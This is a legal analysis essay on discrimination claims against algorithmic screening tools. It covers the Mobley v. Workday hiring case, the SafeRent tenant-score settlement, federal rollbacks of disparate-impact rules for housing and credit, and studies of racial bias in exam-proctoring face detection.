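Workday sells personnel software by subscription. Someone who clicks on a job advertisement often lands on a Workday page within the employer's website, creates an account and uploads a CV. An optional feature, Candidate Skills Match, uses AI to extract the skills listed in the job posting and the application, then rates the match for the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two other features that the applicants challenge: Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. The applicants' lawyers, citing a Workday witness, say people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and received more than 27 million job offers, according to Columbus' BIN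 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. His CV shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so software could infer his race and approximate age. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and got none. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already working as a contractor in a role with matching requirements. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m. Many employers also gave him Workday-branded assessments or personality tests, on which he says people with depression are likely to do worse.

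He sued only Workday, not the employers, under Title VII, the age and disability statutes and Section 1981. A single suit could therefore cover all of his rejections instead of just one employer's, but he had to show that the statutes apply to a software vendor.

### Whether the statutes cover a vendor

Title VII regulates employers, employment agencies and unions, and Workday argued that it was none of these. The court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it had not shown that the statutes covered Workday, but let Mobley amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The EEOC supported the amended complaint, arguing that Workday was both an employment agency and an agent of the employers, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green reports.

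In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the first theory and accepted the second. Under Title VII, an employment agency is someone who regularly undertakes "to procure employees for an employer" or to procure jobs for workers. Lin took "procure" to mean finding people, which does not include screening those who have already applied. Mobley had found each job himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and dealt with Workday only after deciding to apply.

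The agent theory relies on Title VII and the age and disability statutes, which all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had held outside organisations liable as agents when an employer handed over a function it would traditionally perform itself. In *Spirt* (1982), for example, a separate company ran a retirement plan using mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday the task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. Lin saw nothing in the statutes to suggest that it mattered whether software or a person rejected the applicants.

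Workday replied that the words "any agent" only make employers responsible for what their agents do. It cited *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Lin answered that *Miller* protected individuals with limited means who, unlike Workday, worked under an employer's close control. She also imagined a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool would have no discriminatory intent, so unless the law covered the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

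Under Lin's ruling, a vendor's liability as an agent depends on how much of the hiring decision its customers hand over. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove every applicant over forty, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections is an agent, because neither takes part in the choice. Workday says that customers switch the features on, configure them and decide whom to reject. If the evidence supports that, Workday could still win this point, because in 2024 Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

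Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged only that Workday knew about the effects of its tools. He may revive them if he finds evidence in Workday's documents of an intent to discriminate. She let the disparate-impact claims continue, largely because of the number of rejections, which she compared to a single employer rejecting all of 100 qualified applicants with Mobley's traits.

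That comparison favors him. On the 2024 figures, about 1 application in 13 led to an offer. If 100 applications each had that chance independently, the probability that all of them would fail is about 1 in 2,700. But one person's applications are not independent, because every employer sees any weakness in his CV. Nor can the effect of his race be separated from that of his age, health or work history using his rejections alone. They were enough for a complaint, which only has to be plausible, but at trial the applicants will need data on groups.

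### One scoring system as a common policy

Under the age statute, people sue together in a collective action, which each person must choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify applicants nationwide. The group consists of people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have received that result, unless the system rejected the applicant automatically.

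Workday objected that there was no common policy to challenge, because thousands of employers had used different settings for different jobs. Lin found that the recommendation system itself was a common policy. Whether it has a disparate impact on people over forty is a question with the same answer for everyone it scored. Some employers may give the scores more weight than others, but she noted that the effects of a company-wide policy also differ between a large company's regions. The applicants' qualifications did not matter at this stage because their alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, though qualifications could affect who can claim damages.

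In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotion, because thousands of local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. The Court added that a biased test given to every applicant would be different, and Lin cited that passage. Screening software is much closer to such a test than to managers' discretion. Using one model for everyone makes an employer's or vendor's screening more consistent, but it also makes a group lawsuit easier to bring.

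Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, so the notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin replied that alleging widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. In July 2025, she extended the collective to people scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard Mobley had to meet a "low bar". Workday could still ask Lin to dissolve the collective once both sides had gathered evidence.

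### Age claims by job applicants

Workday's best legal argument against the collective is that the relevant clause of the age statute does not mention job applicants. The clause forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that deprives "any individual" of opportunities because of age. The matching clause of Title VII covers "employees or applicants for employment". Congress added the reference to applicants in 1972 but never made the same change to the age statute.

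In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed in *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019). Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, had applied for a job that asked for no more than seven years' experience, a limit that shuts out many older lawyers. Each court heard its case with its full bench, which it does only for important questions.

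Workday relied on these rulings and argued that Congress had considered and failed to pass bills extending the protection to applicants. Lin rejected the argument about Congress on March 6, 2026, noting that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments based on failed bills, according to HR Dive (2026). Her own district court had ruled for applicants in 2017. Workday argued that this ruling no longer counted because *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) had ended the rule that judges must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Lin answered that the 2017 ruling had not depended on deference, and that judges may still adopt an agency's view if they find it persuasive. She found the EEOC's longstanding view that applicants are covered persuasive.

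Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls Workday's arguments "sketchy" and suspects a strategy of delay. That criticism is fair to Workday's argument from failed bills, but not to its argument from the text, which two full appeals courts accepted. The applicants' best textual reply is that "any individual" is broader than "employees", but the age claim is probably still the part of the case most likely to fail on appeal. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit. For now, an older applicant who would lose such a claim in a Chicago court can pursue it through the collective in San Francisco.

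### California law and the amended complaint

Three more named plaintiffs have joined Mobley, and the case now includes claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. In March, Lin dismissed the California claims because the complaint did not connect them to the state. The applicants then alleged that Workday designs and controls its tools at its California headquarters and screens applicants from there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin found this connection sufficient in her order of June 22, 2026. Lin held that California may regulate wrongful conduct within its borders wherever the applicant lives. She also held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable.

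If this holds, applicants in any state could use California law against a vendor that runs its screening from there. The California claims would also survive if the Supreme Court narrowed disparate impact under Title VII.

Jill Hughes, one of the new plaintiffs, is a cancer survivor with asthma. Lin dismissed her disability claim in March because she had not explained how the software could disadvantage someone with those conditions. In her new complaint, Hughes cites medical leave and patterns in a work history that suggest treatment and recovery, and Lin let the claim proceed. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Workday had disputed only whether Hughes had permission to add these allegations, not whether they were sufficient. The theory that software can discriminate against people based on illnesses it infers from their CVs is therefore still untested. Lin dismissed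 a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

### The evidence and the next hearing

The applicants have had mixed success in getting evidence. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results. The ruling removes much of the benefit that disparate-impact plaintiffs expect from discovery, because a vendor that runs its bias tests through its lawyers may be able to withhold the results.

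On September 14, the applicants asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked her to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those people. It also says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the records contain no data on it, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday adds that the applicants, in their own statements, describe the same silence or rejection from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

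Comparing employers with and without the software is a sensible way to test its effect, but these statements come from people who joined a lawsuit because employers had rejected them, so they cannot show whether older applicants did worse than younger ones where the feature was on. The missing age data is a more serious problem for the applicants, since nobody can calculate selection rates by age group without knowing who belongs to each group. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation dates or work history could be used to estimate age when identifying people to notify. An expert could try the same method when analyzing the scores, with some error. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

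### Whether accurate prediction is a justification

If the applicants prove a disparity, the outcome will depend on the business necessity defence. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), expect this defence to succeed in most cases. Courts often accept a selection method if it predicts how people will do in the job. Machine learning finds such predictors, so once an employer has chosen a legitimate goal, almost any accurate model could meet that test.

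Suppose employees who live near a warehouse stay longer, so a model ranks applicants by postcode. In a segregated city, that could exclude most Black applicants. The model would probably still be lawful on this view, because the correlation is real and employers have good reason to want people to stay. Barocas and Selbst also doubt that searching for a less harmful alternative would help much. A fairer model may need better data, which can be expensive to collect, and the employer may not know in advance which data would help.

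Pauline Kim agrees that applying existing doctrine mechanically would miss much of this bias, but in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) she argues that Title VII can still reach it. The statute forbids employers to "classify" workers and applicants in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex, and these models classify people. She would require an employer to show that a model is statistically valid and makes substantive sense, which includes showing that errors or bias in the data did not produce the result. The warehouse would have to justify its use of postcodes with more than a correlation. In return, she would let an employer avoid liability if its overall results show no disparity.

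The Supreme Court's older cases give Kim some support. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), an employer defended its tests with a study linking scores to supervisors' rankings of employees. The Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what standards the supervisors had used. A model that predicts managers' ratings would be open to the same objection. Barocas and Selbst are more likely to be right when a model predicts something objective, such as length of service. Their prediction would be stronger still if courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's view that a practice need only rationally serve a valid purpose.

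Some of Workday's features may be easier to defend than others. Candidate Skills Match, as Workday describes it, compares an applicant's skills with those the employer asked for, which is close to an ordinary job requirement. The applicants allege that another tool learns from an employer's existing staff and favours similar people, which would be much harder to justify if those staff were mostly young and white. Workday disputes that allegation. The defence also requires a practice to be related to "the position in question", so Workday may be entitled to defend its software one job at a time, even though the applicants can sue together only if the software is one policy.

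### Drivers and couriers

Ride-hailing drivers and couriers usually have no claim under Title VII, because the platforms treat them as independent contractors. Courts decide whether a worker is an employee by looking at who controls how the work is done, whatever the contract says, but a driver must establish employee status before a court will consider any discrimination.

Uber removed Thomas Liu, an Asian American driver, after his average passenger rating fell below the company's minimum. He sued under Title VII, arguing that passengers rate non-white drivers more harshly. In *Liu v. Uber* (2021), a federal judge accepted that research on similar practices can support an inference that a company's practice causes a disparity. But Liu had reported only his own dismissal, and the judge refused to infer a disparity from "a single data point". Liu could not easily show more because only Uber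 knew how ratings differed by race. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit repeated that awareness of a harmful effect is not intent.

Ratings let a company act on its customers' prejudices. In *Diaz v. Pan American* (1971), an appeals court held that an airline cannot refuse to hire men as cabin crew on the grounds that passengers prefer women. A platform that removes contractors with low ratings can end up similarly excluding people because of customers' preferences.

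Uber periodically asks drivers to take a selfie, which software compares with their account photo, and a failed match can lead to suspension. If the software fails more often on dark-skinned faces, Black drivers will lose more work. Section 1981 protects contractors as well as employees, but a driver would have to prove that Uber treated him worse because of his race, and a software error does not prove that. Few such disputes reach a judge, because the platforms' contracts usually send them to private arbitration.

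British law covers more of these workers. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, lost his Uber Eats account after the company said his selfies did not match his photograph. He brought a race discrimination claim in an employment tribunal, which refused to dismiss it. Uber settled in 2024, so the tribunal never ruled on the software.

Some American states and cities have extended some protection against discrimination to independent contractors. California's Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, forbids app companies to remove drivers because of a protected trait. But drivers must bring those claims under the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which generally requires proof of intent. New York City's human rights law counts most independent contractors as employees and allows disparate-impact claims, so a courier there could challenge a face check without proving intent.

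## SafeRent and the scoring of tenants and borrowers

Title VII lists the kinds of organisation it binds, so Workday could argue that the law did not cover it. The Fair Housing Act mostly lists forbidden acts without saying who must commit them, so applicants can more easily use it against a company that scores them for a landlord. The best-known such case is *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, which two rejected tenants and a local anti-poverty organisation filed in Massachusetts in May 2022.

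### The score and the voucher

SafeRent sells landlords a score between 200 and 800 that purports to predict how well an applicant will perform as a tenant. According to the *Amended Complaint* (2022), filed by the National Consumer Law Center and other lawyers for the tenants, the formula used credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions, and counted debts unrelated to renting. A landlord chose the minimum score, say 500, and could also accept applicants in a lower band, say 450 to 499, on conditions such as a larger deposit. The landlord could not change the formula. SafeRent kept the weights secret and did not show landlords the credit records behind a score.

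Mary Louis, a Black woman in her fifties, applied for a flat near Boston in 2021. Her housing voucher, a federal subsidy that a local housing authority pays directly to the landlord, covered about 69% of her rent. Metropolitan, the company managing the building, turned her down because of her score. She offered references from a landlord and an employer, but Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She had to take a flat that cost $200 a month more, in a high-crime area. The other tenant, Monica Douglas, also lost a flat because of her score, but won it back on appeal with help from a housing group.

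SafeRent's formula did not account for vouchers. According to the complaint, Massachusetts housing authorities paid landlords an average of $1,159 a month for each voucher holder, while the tenant spent $423 on rent and utilities. If such a tenant paid nothing for a month, the landlord would still receive at least 73% of the rent. The authority also pays more if the tenant loses her job. A score that leaves this out probably overstates the risk of unpaid rent. SafeRent could still have defended the score, because it also advertised that high-scoring tenants look after the property and stay longer, and vouchers do not cover damage.

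The tenants had no figures for SafeRent scores by race, so they relied on ordinary credit scores. In October 2021, the median was 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers. About 18% of white consumers had subprime scores, compared with 32% of Hispanic and 45% of Black consumers.

The plaintiffs claimed under both federal and state law that the score had a disparate impact by race. They also claimed that it had a disparate impact on voucher holders of every race. They had to bring this second claim under Massachusetts law, which protects people who pay rent with public assistance, because the Fair Housing Act does not list source of income as a protected trait. A white voucher holder refused with the same score would have had a claim under Massachusetts law but not under the federal Act.

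### How the Act covers companies that are not landlords

SafeRent asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it was not a landlord and had no authority to make housing decisions. In her *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (July 2023), Judge Angel Kelley refused to dismiss the housing claims. She relied on two clauses of the Act, neither of which is limited to people who own or manage homes. The first forbids anyone to refuse to rent or sell a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race or another protected trait. The second forbids discrimination in the terms of a sale or rental, or in services connected with it.

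She also pointed to a regulation from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that makes a person liable for their own conduct if it results in a discriminatory housing practice. On the facts alleged, SafeRent "effectively controls" the decision, because it alone knows how to calculate the score and landlords follow the result. The Justice Department (2023) had also argued, in a statement to the court, that the work of tenant-screening companies falls squarely within the Act.

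A third clause covers anyone who makes, prints or publishes a discriminatory housing advertisement, so a newspaper can be liable for one that a landlord wrote.

Lawyers have tried to extend the services clause further. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners in Illinois allege that the insurer's AI disproportionately flags their claims for extra scrutiny. Law360's *Judge: Insurance-Home Sale Connection Claims Save AI Claims Handling Case* (2023) reports that the judge let part of the suit continue on the theory that home insurance is a service connected with the sale of a home, while acknowledging that this stretches the Act to its limits. The theory works because buyers usually need home insurance to get a mortgage, so it would not help someone whose car insurer used the same software.

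### CoreLogic and the question of who decides

SafeRent had already litigated this point in Connecticut under its former name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*, filed in 2018. The case concerned CrimSAFE, a product that searches criminal records. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, whom an accident had left unable to walk or speak, to leave a nursing home and live with her. Her landlord refused after CrimSAFE reported a disqualifying record, an old shoplifting charge that had never led to a conviction. The plaintiffs argued that excluding people over a charge alone disproportionately denies housing to Black and Hispanic renters, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs in both cases.

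In 2019, the Connecticut judge held that the Act could apply to a screening company. She reasoned that a landlord could otherwise discriminate through an intermediary and defeat the law. But after a trial she ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims, because the evidence did not show that the company itself had denied anyone a home or made one unavailable. The landlord had chosen which kinds of offence would count and how many years back to look, and CrimSAFE compared the records with those choices.

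That decision came out on July 20, 2023, six days before Kelley's. Kelley distinguished it because it concerned a different product and followed a trial, whereas she had to assume that the tenants' allegations were true. The difference between the products will probably matter longer. SafeRent chose the factors and their weights and left the landlord only the cut-off, while a landlord using CrimSAFE wrote most of the rule. SafeRent could have argued at trial that choosing the cut-off is the real decision, since a landlord with a minimum of 400 would accept many people whom a landlord with a minimum of 500 rejects. The tenants could have replied that SafeRent's formula determines how applicants rank, whatever the cut-off.

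If other courts follow both rulings, a vendor can reduce its legal risk by giving customers more settings to choose, even if most accept the defaults. An applicant could still sue the landlord, as Louis did. But a landlord has data only on its own applicants, while the vendor has data from hundreds of buildings, which could reveal a disparity. The Connecticut plaintiffs appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for Connecticut, New York and Vermont. It is unclear whether it has ruled.

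### Inclusive Communities and the cause of a disparity

Both cases depended on *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court decided 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Texas agency, which distributed tax credits to developers of low-income housing, had approved credits for 49.7% of the units proposed in areas where less than 10% of residents were white, but for only 37.4% of those proposed in areas where more than 90% were. A Dallas group that helped Black families move to the suburbs argued that this kept the city segregated.

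The Court allowed the claim for two main reasons. First, the words "otherwise make unavailable" refer to the consequences of an action, not the actor's intent. Second, Congress kept that wording when it amended the Act in 1988, knowing that every appeals court to consider the question had allowed such claims.

The Court also set limits. A plaintiff must identify a policy and show that it causes the disparity, a requirement the Court called "robust causality". A defendant may then show that the policy serves a valid interest. The Court said the doctrine exists to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary" barriers. The Dallas group lost when the case returned to the trial court because it had challenged the officials' general use of discretion without identifying a specific policy that caused the disparity.

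A single formula that scores every applicant is much easier to identify as a policy, though proving what it causes is harder. SafeRent and Metropolitan objected that credit history was only one ingredient of the score, and that the tenants had no figures on who was refused. Kelley answered that nearly all the other ingredients also reflect a person's finances, and that even an eviction may result from unpaid rent. If Black and Hispanic applicants tend to have worse credit, and worse credit lowers the score, they will predictably be refused more often. The tenants could not say how the ingredients were weighted because SafeRent would not disclose it, and Kelley declined to hold that against the tenants so early in the case.

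The Supreme Court had also said that the causation requirement protects defendants from liability for disparities "they did not create". SafeRent did not create the gap in wealth between Black and white families. Kelley replied that the company chose a measure that reflects the gap, and that this choice affects who gets a home. Her answer fits the older cases better than SafeRent's argument does. In *Griggs*, Duke Power was liable for requiring a diploma from people who had attended North Carolina's segregated schools, even though it had not created those schools.

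The tenants would have needed better evidence at trial. Their credit figures describe the whole population, but their race claims concerned only voucher holders, who all have low incomes. The racial gap in scores may be smaller within that group, and SafeRent's own records could have shown whether it was.

### The settlement and the questions it left open

The parties signed a settlement in March 2024, and Kelley gave it final approval that November. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, of which up to $1.175 million was for voucher holders in Massachusetts whom landlords had refused because of their scores. The lawyers received $1.1 million for fees and costs, and the two named tenants received $10,000 each.

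SafeRent also agreed to change its product for at least five years. It may use a score to recommend accepting or refusing an applicant with a voucher only if civil rights experts have tested the formula and found it fair. Otherwise, the landlord receives only background information and must make its own decision. SafeRent must also train its customers in the limits of its scores. These changes do more than the payment, because they remove the automatic refusal that Louis could not appeal. But they do not help Black applicants without vouchers, though the same concerns about credit history apply to them.

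SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. No court decided whether its scores had a disparate impact, whether credit history predicts how a voucher holder will behave as a tenant, or whether a formula without unrelated debts, which the tenants had proposed as a less harmful alternative, would have worked as well. The settlement does not bind other screening companies. Other judges may find Kelley's ruling on the scope of the Act persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

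### HUD's proposal to remove its rule

Since 2013, HUD's regulations have contained a three-stage test for disparate impact similar to the one in employment law. The first Trump administration tried to replace it in 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the new version before it took effect, and HUD formally restored the 2013 test in 2023.

In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete the test without replacing it. It cites Executive Order 14281 and *Loper Bright*, the ruling against deference to agencies that Workday also invoked. HUD makes a fair point that a regulation adds little certainty if judges will decide for themselves what the Act means. Its summary of the existing rule is less fair because, like the White House's account of the doctrine, it omits the defence of justification, which HUD acknowledges later in the proposal.

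HUD allowed 30 days for comments instead of its usual 60. In mid-2026, the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal, and HUD does not appear to have issued a final version by December.

Even if HUD finalizes the proposal, *Inclusive Communities* would remain in force. So would the regulation on liability for one's own conduct that Kelley cited against SafeRent, since the proposal does not change that section. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, expects the main harm to be uncertainty. Courts in different regions would apply different tests, and lawyers might then refuse to represent tenants who can't pay them. HUD has also revoked earlier guidance on the Act, as the National Apartment Association notes, so landlords and screening companies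 have less official advice on what the law requires.

### Borrowers and the effects test

Unlike Louis, a borrower who is refused credit has a right to know why. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. "Your score was too low" is not specific enough, so a lender using a complex model has to work out which factors lowered her score. A landlord who refuses someone because of a screening report must name the company that supplied it and tell the applicant that she can get a copy and dispute errors, but does not have to explain the decision.

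These notices help a borrower correct a mistake in her file or improve her chances next time, but they are of little use for proving discrimination. A woman refused a loan for a short credit history cannot tell from the notice how often the lender refuses men for the same reason, or whether a different model would have approved her.

That second kind of problem calls for disparate impact, which the credit regulations had called the "effects test" since 1977. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes those regulations, removed the test. The new text states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A neutral factor now counts as discrimination only if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected trait, intending to help or harm people because of that trait. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed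 Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) explains that a claim will need evidence of intentional bias, such as emails. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and left the duty to give reasons unchanged.

Suppose a bank uses one model for all its loans, and the model marks down applicants from certain postcodes where most residents are Black. If the bank refuses someone a mortgage, she can still bring a disparate-impact claim, because the Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy or repair a home and loans secured on one. If it refuses her a car loan, the CFPB's reading leaves her without a federal claim unless she can prove intent. She might still have a claim under state law. The National Consumer Law Center counts credit discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi, and describes those of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as strong, but not every state's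 law allows claims based on effects.

The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two consulting firms sued to overturn the rule on May 27, 2026. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the rule contradicts the Act, that the CFPB neglected the costs and allowed only 32 days for comments, and that its acting director holds the post unlawfully. One of the firms, SolasAI, makes software that detects and reduces bias in credit models. Both firms say they have already lost work because lenders are reducing their testing. The firms have a financial interest in saying so, but their account is early evidence that some lenders tested their models because of the threat of liability.

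The CFPB has a respectable case on the wording of the statute. The credit Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" a trait and has no phrase like "otherwise make unavailable". The Alliance replies that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" when it recognised disparate impact in *Griggs*, but the quoted passage is the Court's own wording, not the text of Title VII. The Alliance also relies on bills from 1995 and 1997, which Congress did not pass, that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. Judge Lin rejected the same kind of argument when Workday made it.

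Its argument from the Act's history is more persuasive. A Senate committee cited *Griggs* with approval when Congress expanded the Act in 1976, the regulation adopted the effects test the next year, and Congress later amended the Act several times without removing the test. The Supreme Court gave weight to a similar history in *Inclusive Communities*, but there Congress had acted with appeals-court rulings already in place, and there are far fewer such rulings on the credit Act.

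The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which is representing them. After *Loper Bright*, a judge hearing an ordinary borrower's case does not have to accept the CFPB's reading either. But the Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Lenders may therefore escape liability for some loans they refuse while the litigation continues.

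### Whether existing law is enough

Some opponents of new AI laws cite SafeRent as evidence that none are needed. *Existing laws already fight AI housing discrimination*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, points out that landlords and lenders have used algorithms for decades under ordinary discrimination statutes. The original complaint never uses the word "AI", and Louis obtained her settlement without a special AI statute. The Foundation argues that bills such as those in Virginia and Colorado would add costly disclosure duties based on guesses about future harm.

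The Foundation is right that the label makes no legal difference and that Louis could sue without a new statute. But her case depended entirely on disparate impact. Nobody alleged that SafeRent intended to exclude Black tenants, and even the state-law claim about vouchers concerned the score's effects. The Foundation observes that modern "digital redlining" has no obvious villains to prosecute. If so, a law that punishes only intentional discrimination will rarely apply to it.

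In 2023, the Justice Department and HUD supported Louis's use of that doctrine. HUD's general counsel said that screening companies must avoid unjustified disparate impacts whether or not they use an algorithm, according to the Justice Department. Both departments have since turned against the doctrine. That leaves mostly private plaintiffs to enforce existing housing law, and the groups that help them have lost money and staff. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) says that attempts to withdraw federal funding forced some local groups to close temporarily and most to cut services. Those groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. The Alliance attributes the fall to reduced capacity rather than less discrimination, which is plausible, but complaint figures alone can't prove it.

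## Exam software that watches students' faces

Proctoring software uses students' webcams to look for signs of cheating during exams taken at home. Universities adopted it widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. Education is a covered sector, and nearly every college must follow Titles VI and IX because it accepts federal money. Yet a Black student whose face the software fails to detect has a weaker legal position than Mary Louis had with her tenant score. Private plaintiffs cannot use Title VI to challenge unintended racial effects, and since July 2026 the Education Department has refused to use it that way on their behalf.

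### From the webcam to an accusation

The software first checks that someone is at the desk. It does this with face detection, which finds a face in an image without identifying the person. Some products also use face recognition to check the student's identity. For face detection, according to Proctorio's *Setting the Record Straight*, the company chose a method from OpenCV, a free library of computer vision software. The method relies on Haar features, which compare the brightness of neighbouring patches of an image. The eyes, for instance, are usually darker than the cheeks below them. These contrasts shrink in a dim or backlit room, especially on dark skin, and the detector may miss the face.

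Many products also track the student's head or eyes and flag anyone who looks away from the screen or moves unusually. Other flags mark an empty frame, a second person or a lost internet connection. Respondus Monitor, which at least 1,500 American universities use, combines the flags into a "priority score" of low, medium or high and lists the high-scoring recordings first on the instructor's page. The instructor then watches the flagged passages and decides whether to accuse the student of cheating.

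The software can also do harm before any instructor is involved. In 2020, Areeb Khan, a law student in New York, tried to log in to a practice bar exam and got a message that the program could not identify his face because of poor lighting. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* reports that he tried again in his bathroom, the brightest room in his flat, and that this also failed.

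### A test on 11,000 faces

Lucy Satheesan, a student at a college that used Proctorio, examined the code of its browser extension in 2021 and found face-detection files with the same names as OpenCV's. She ran the OpenCV models on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a collection of photographs labelled by race. The models failed to find a face in 57% of the images labelled as showing Black faces, 41% for Middle Eastern faces, 40% for white faces, 37% for East Asian faces, 35% for Southeast Asian or Indian faces and 33% for Latino faces. Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* also reports that the models in Proctorio's product performed identically on the same set of faces, and that an outside security researcher reproduced the analysis.

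Proctorio objects that FairFace includes children, cartoons, side views and people hiding their faces, and that none of its pictures came from a webcam. The company says it trains its own models on webcam images, and that outside auditors have found "no measurable bias". Proctorio also says that researchers who tested its models used outdated files or decoys it had planted.

The objection to the photographs is a valid reason to doubt the absolute numbers. Nobody would buy a detector that missed 40% of white students in real exams, so 57% shouldn't be read as the failure rate for Black students either. The objection does less to explain the gap between the groups, unless the awkward pictures are mostly of Black people. The audits could settle the matter, but Proctorio offers the reports to current and prospective customers, not to the students it films.

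### Flags in four university courses

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) is a better test because it uses real exams. The study covers Respondus Monitor reports on about 357 students at the University of Louisville, from one exam in each of four large science courses in autumn 2020. The researchers sorted the students into three groups by skin tone, using the photograph each student takes at the start of the exam.

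| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium skin (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Flags for being missing from the frame | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time under a flag | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Students with darker skin were also significantly more likely to get a medium or high priority score. The software failed to detect darker-skinned students for 22% of the exam, compared with 8% for lighter-skinned students.

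Men and women did not differ significantly on most measures, although the software detected men's faces slightly less often. Women with darker skin fared worst, receiving 5.6 times as many flags as women with lighter skin.

To check whether behavior explained the gap, the researchers watched the recordings of the 298 students whose videos were still available. They found no significant difference between the groups in looking away, leaving the frame, covering the face or apparent cheating. Twelve students, none of them Black, seemed to be cheating, and the software had given eight of the twelve a low priority score. Students with darker or medium skin were somewhat more likely to have the light behind or beside them. That may account for part of the gap, but across all students the position of the light did not predict flags.

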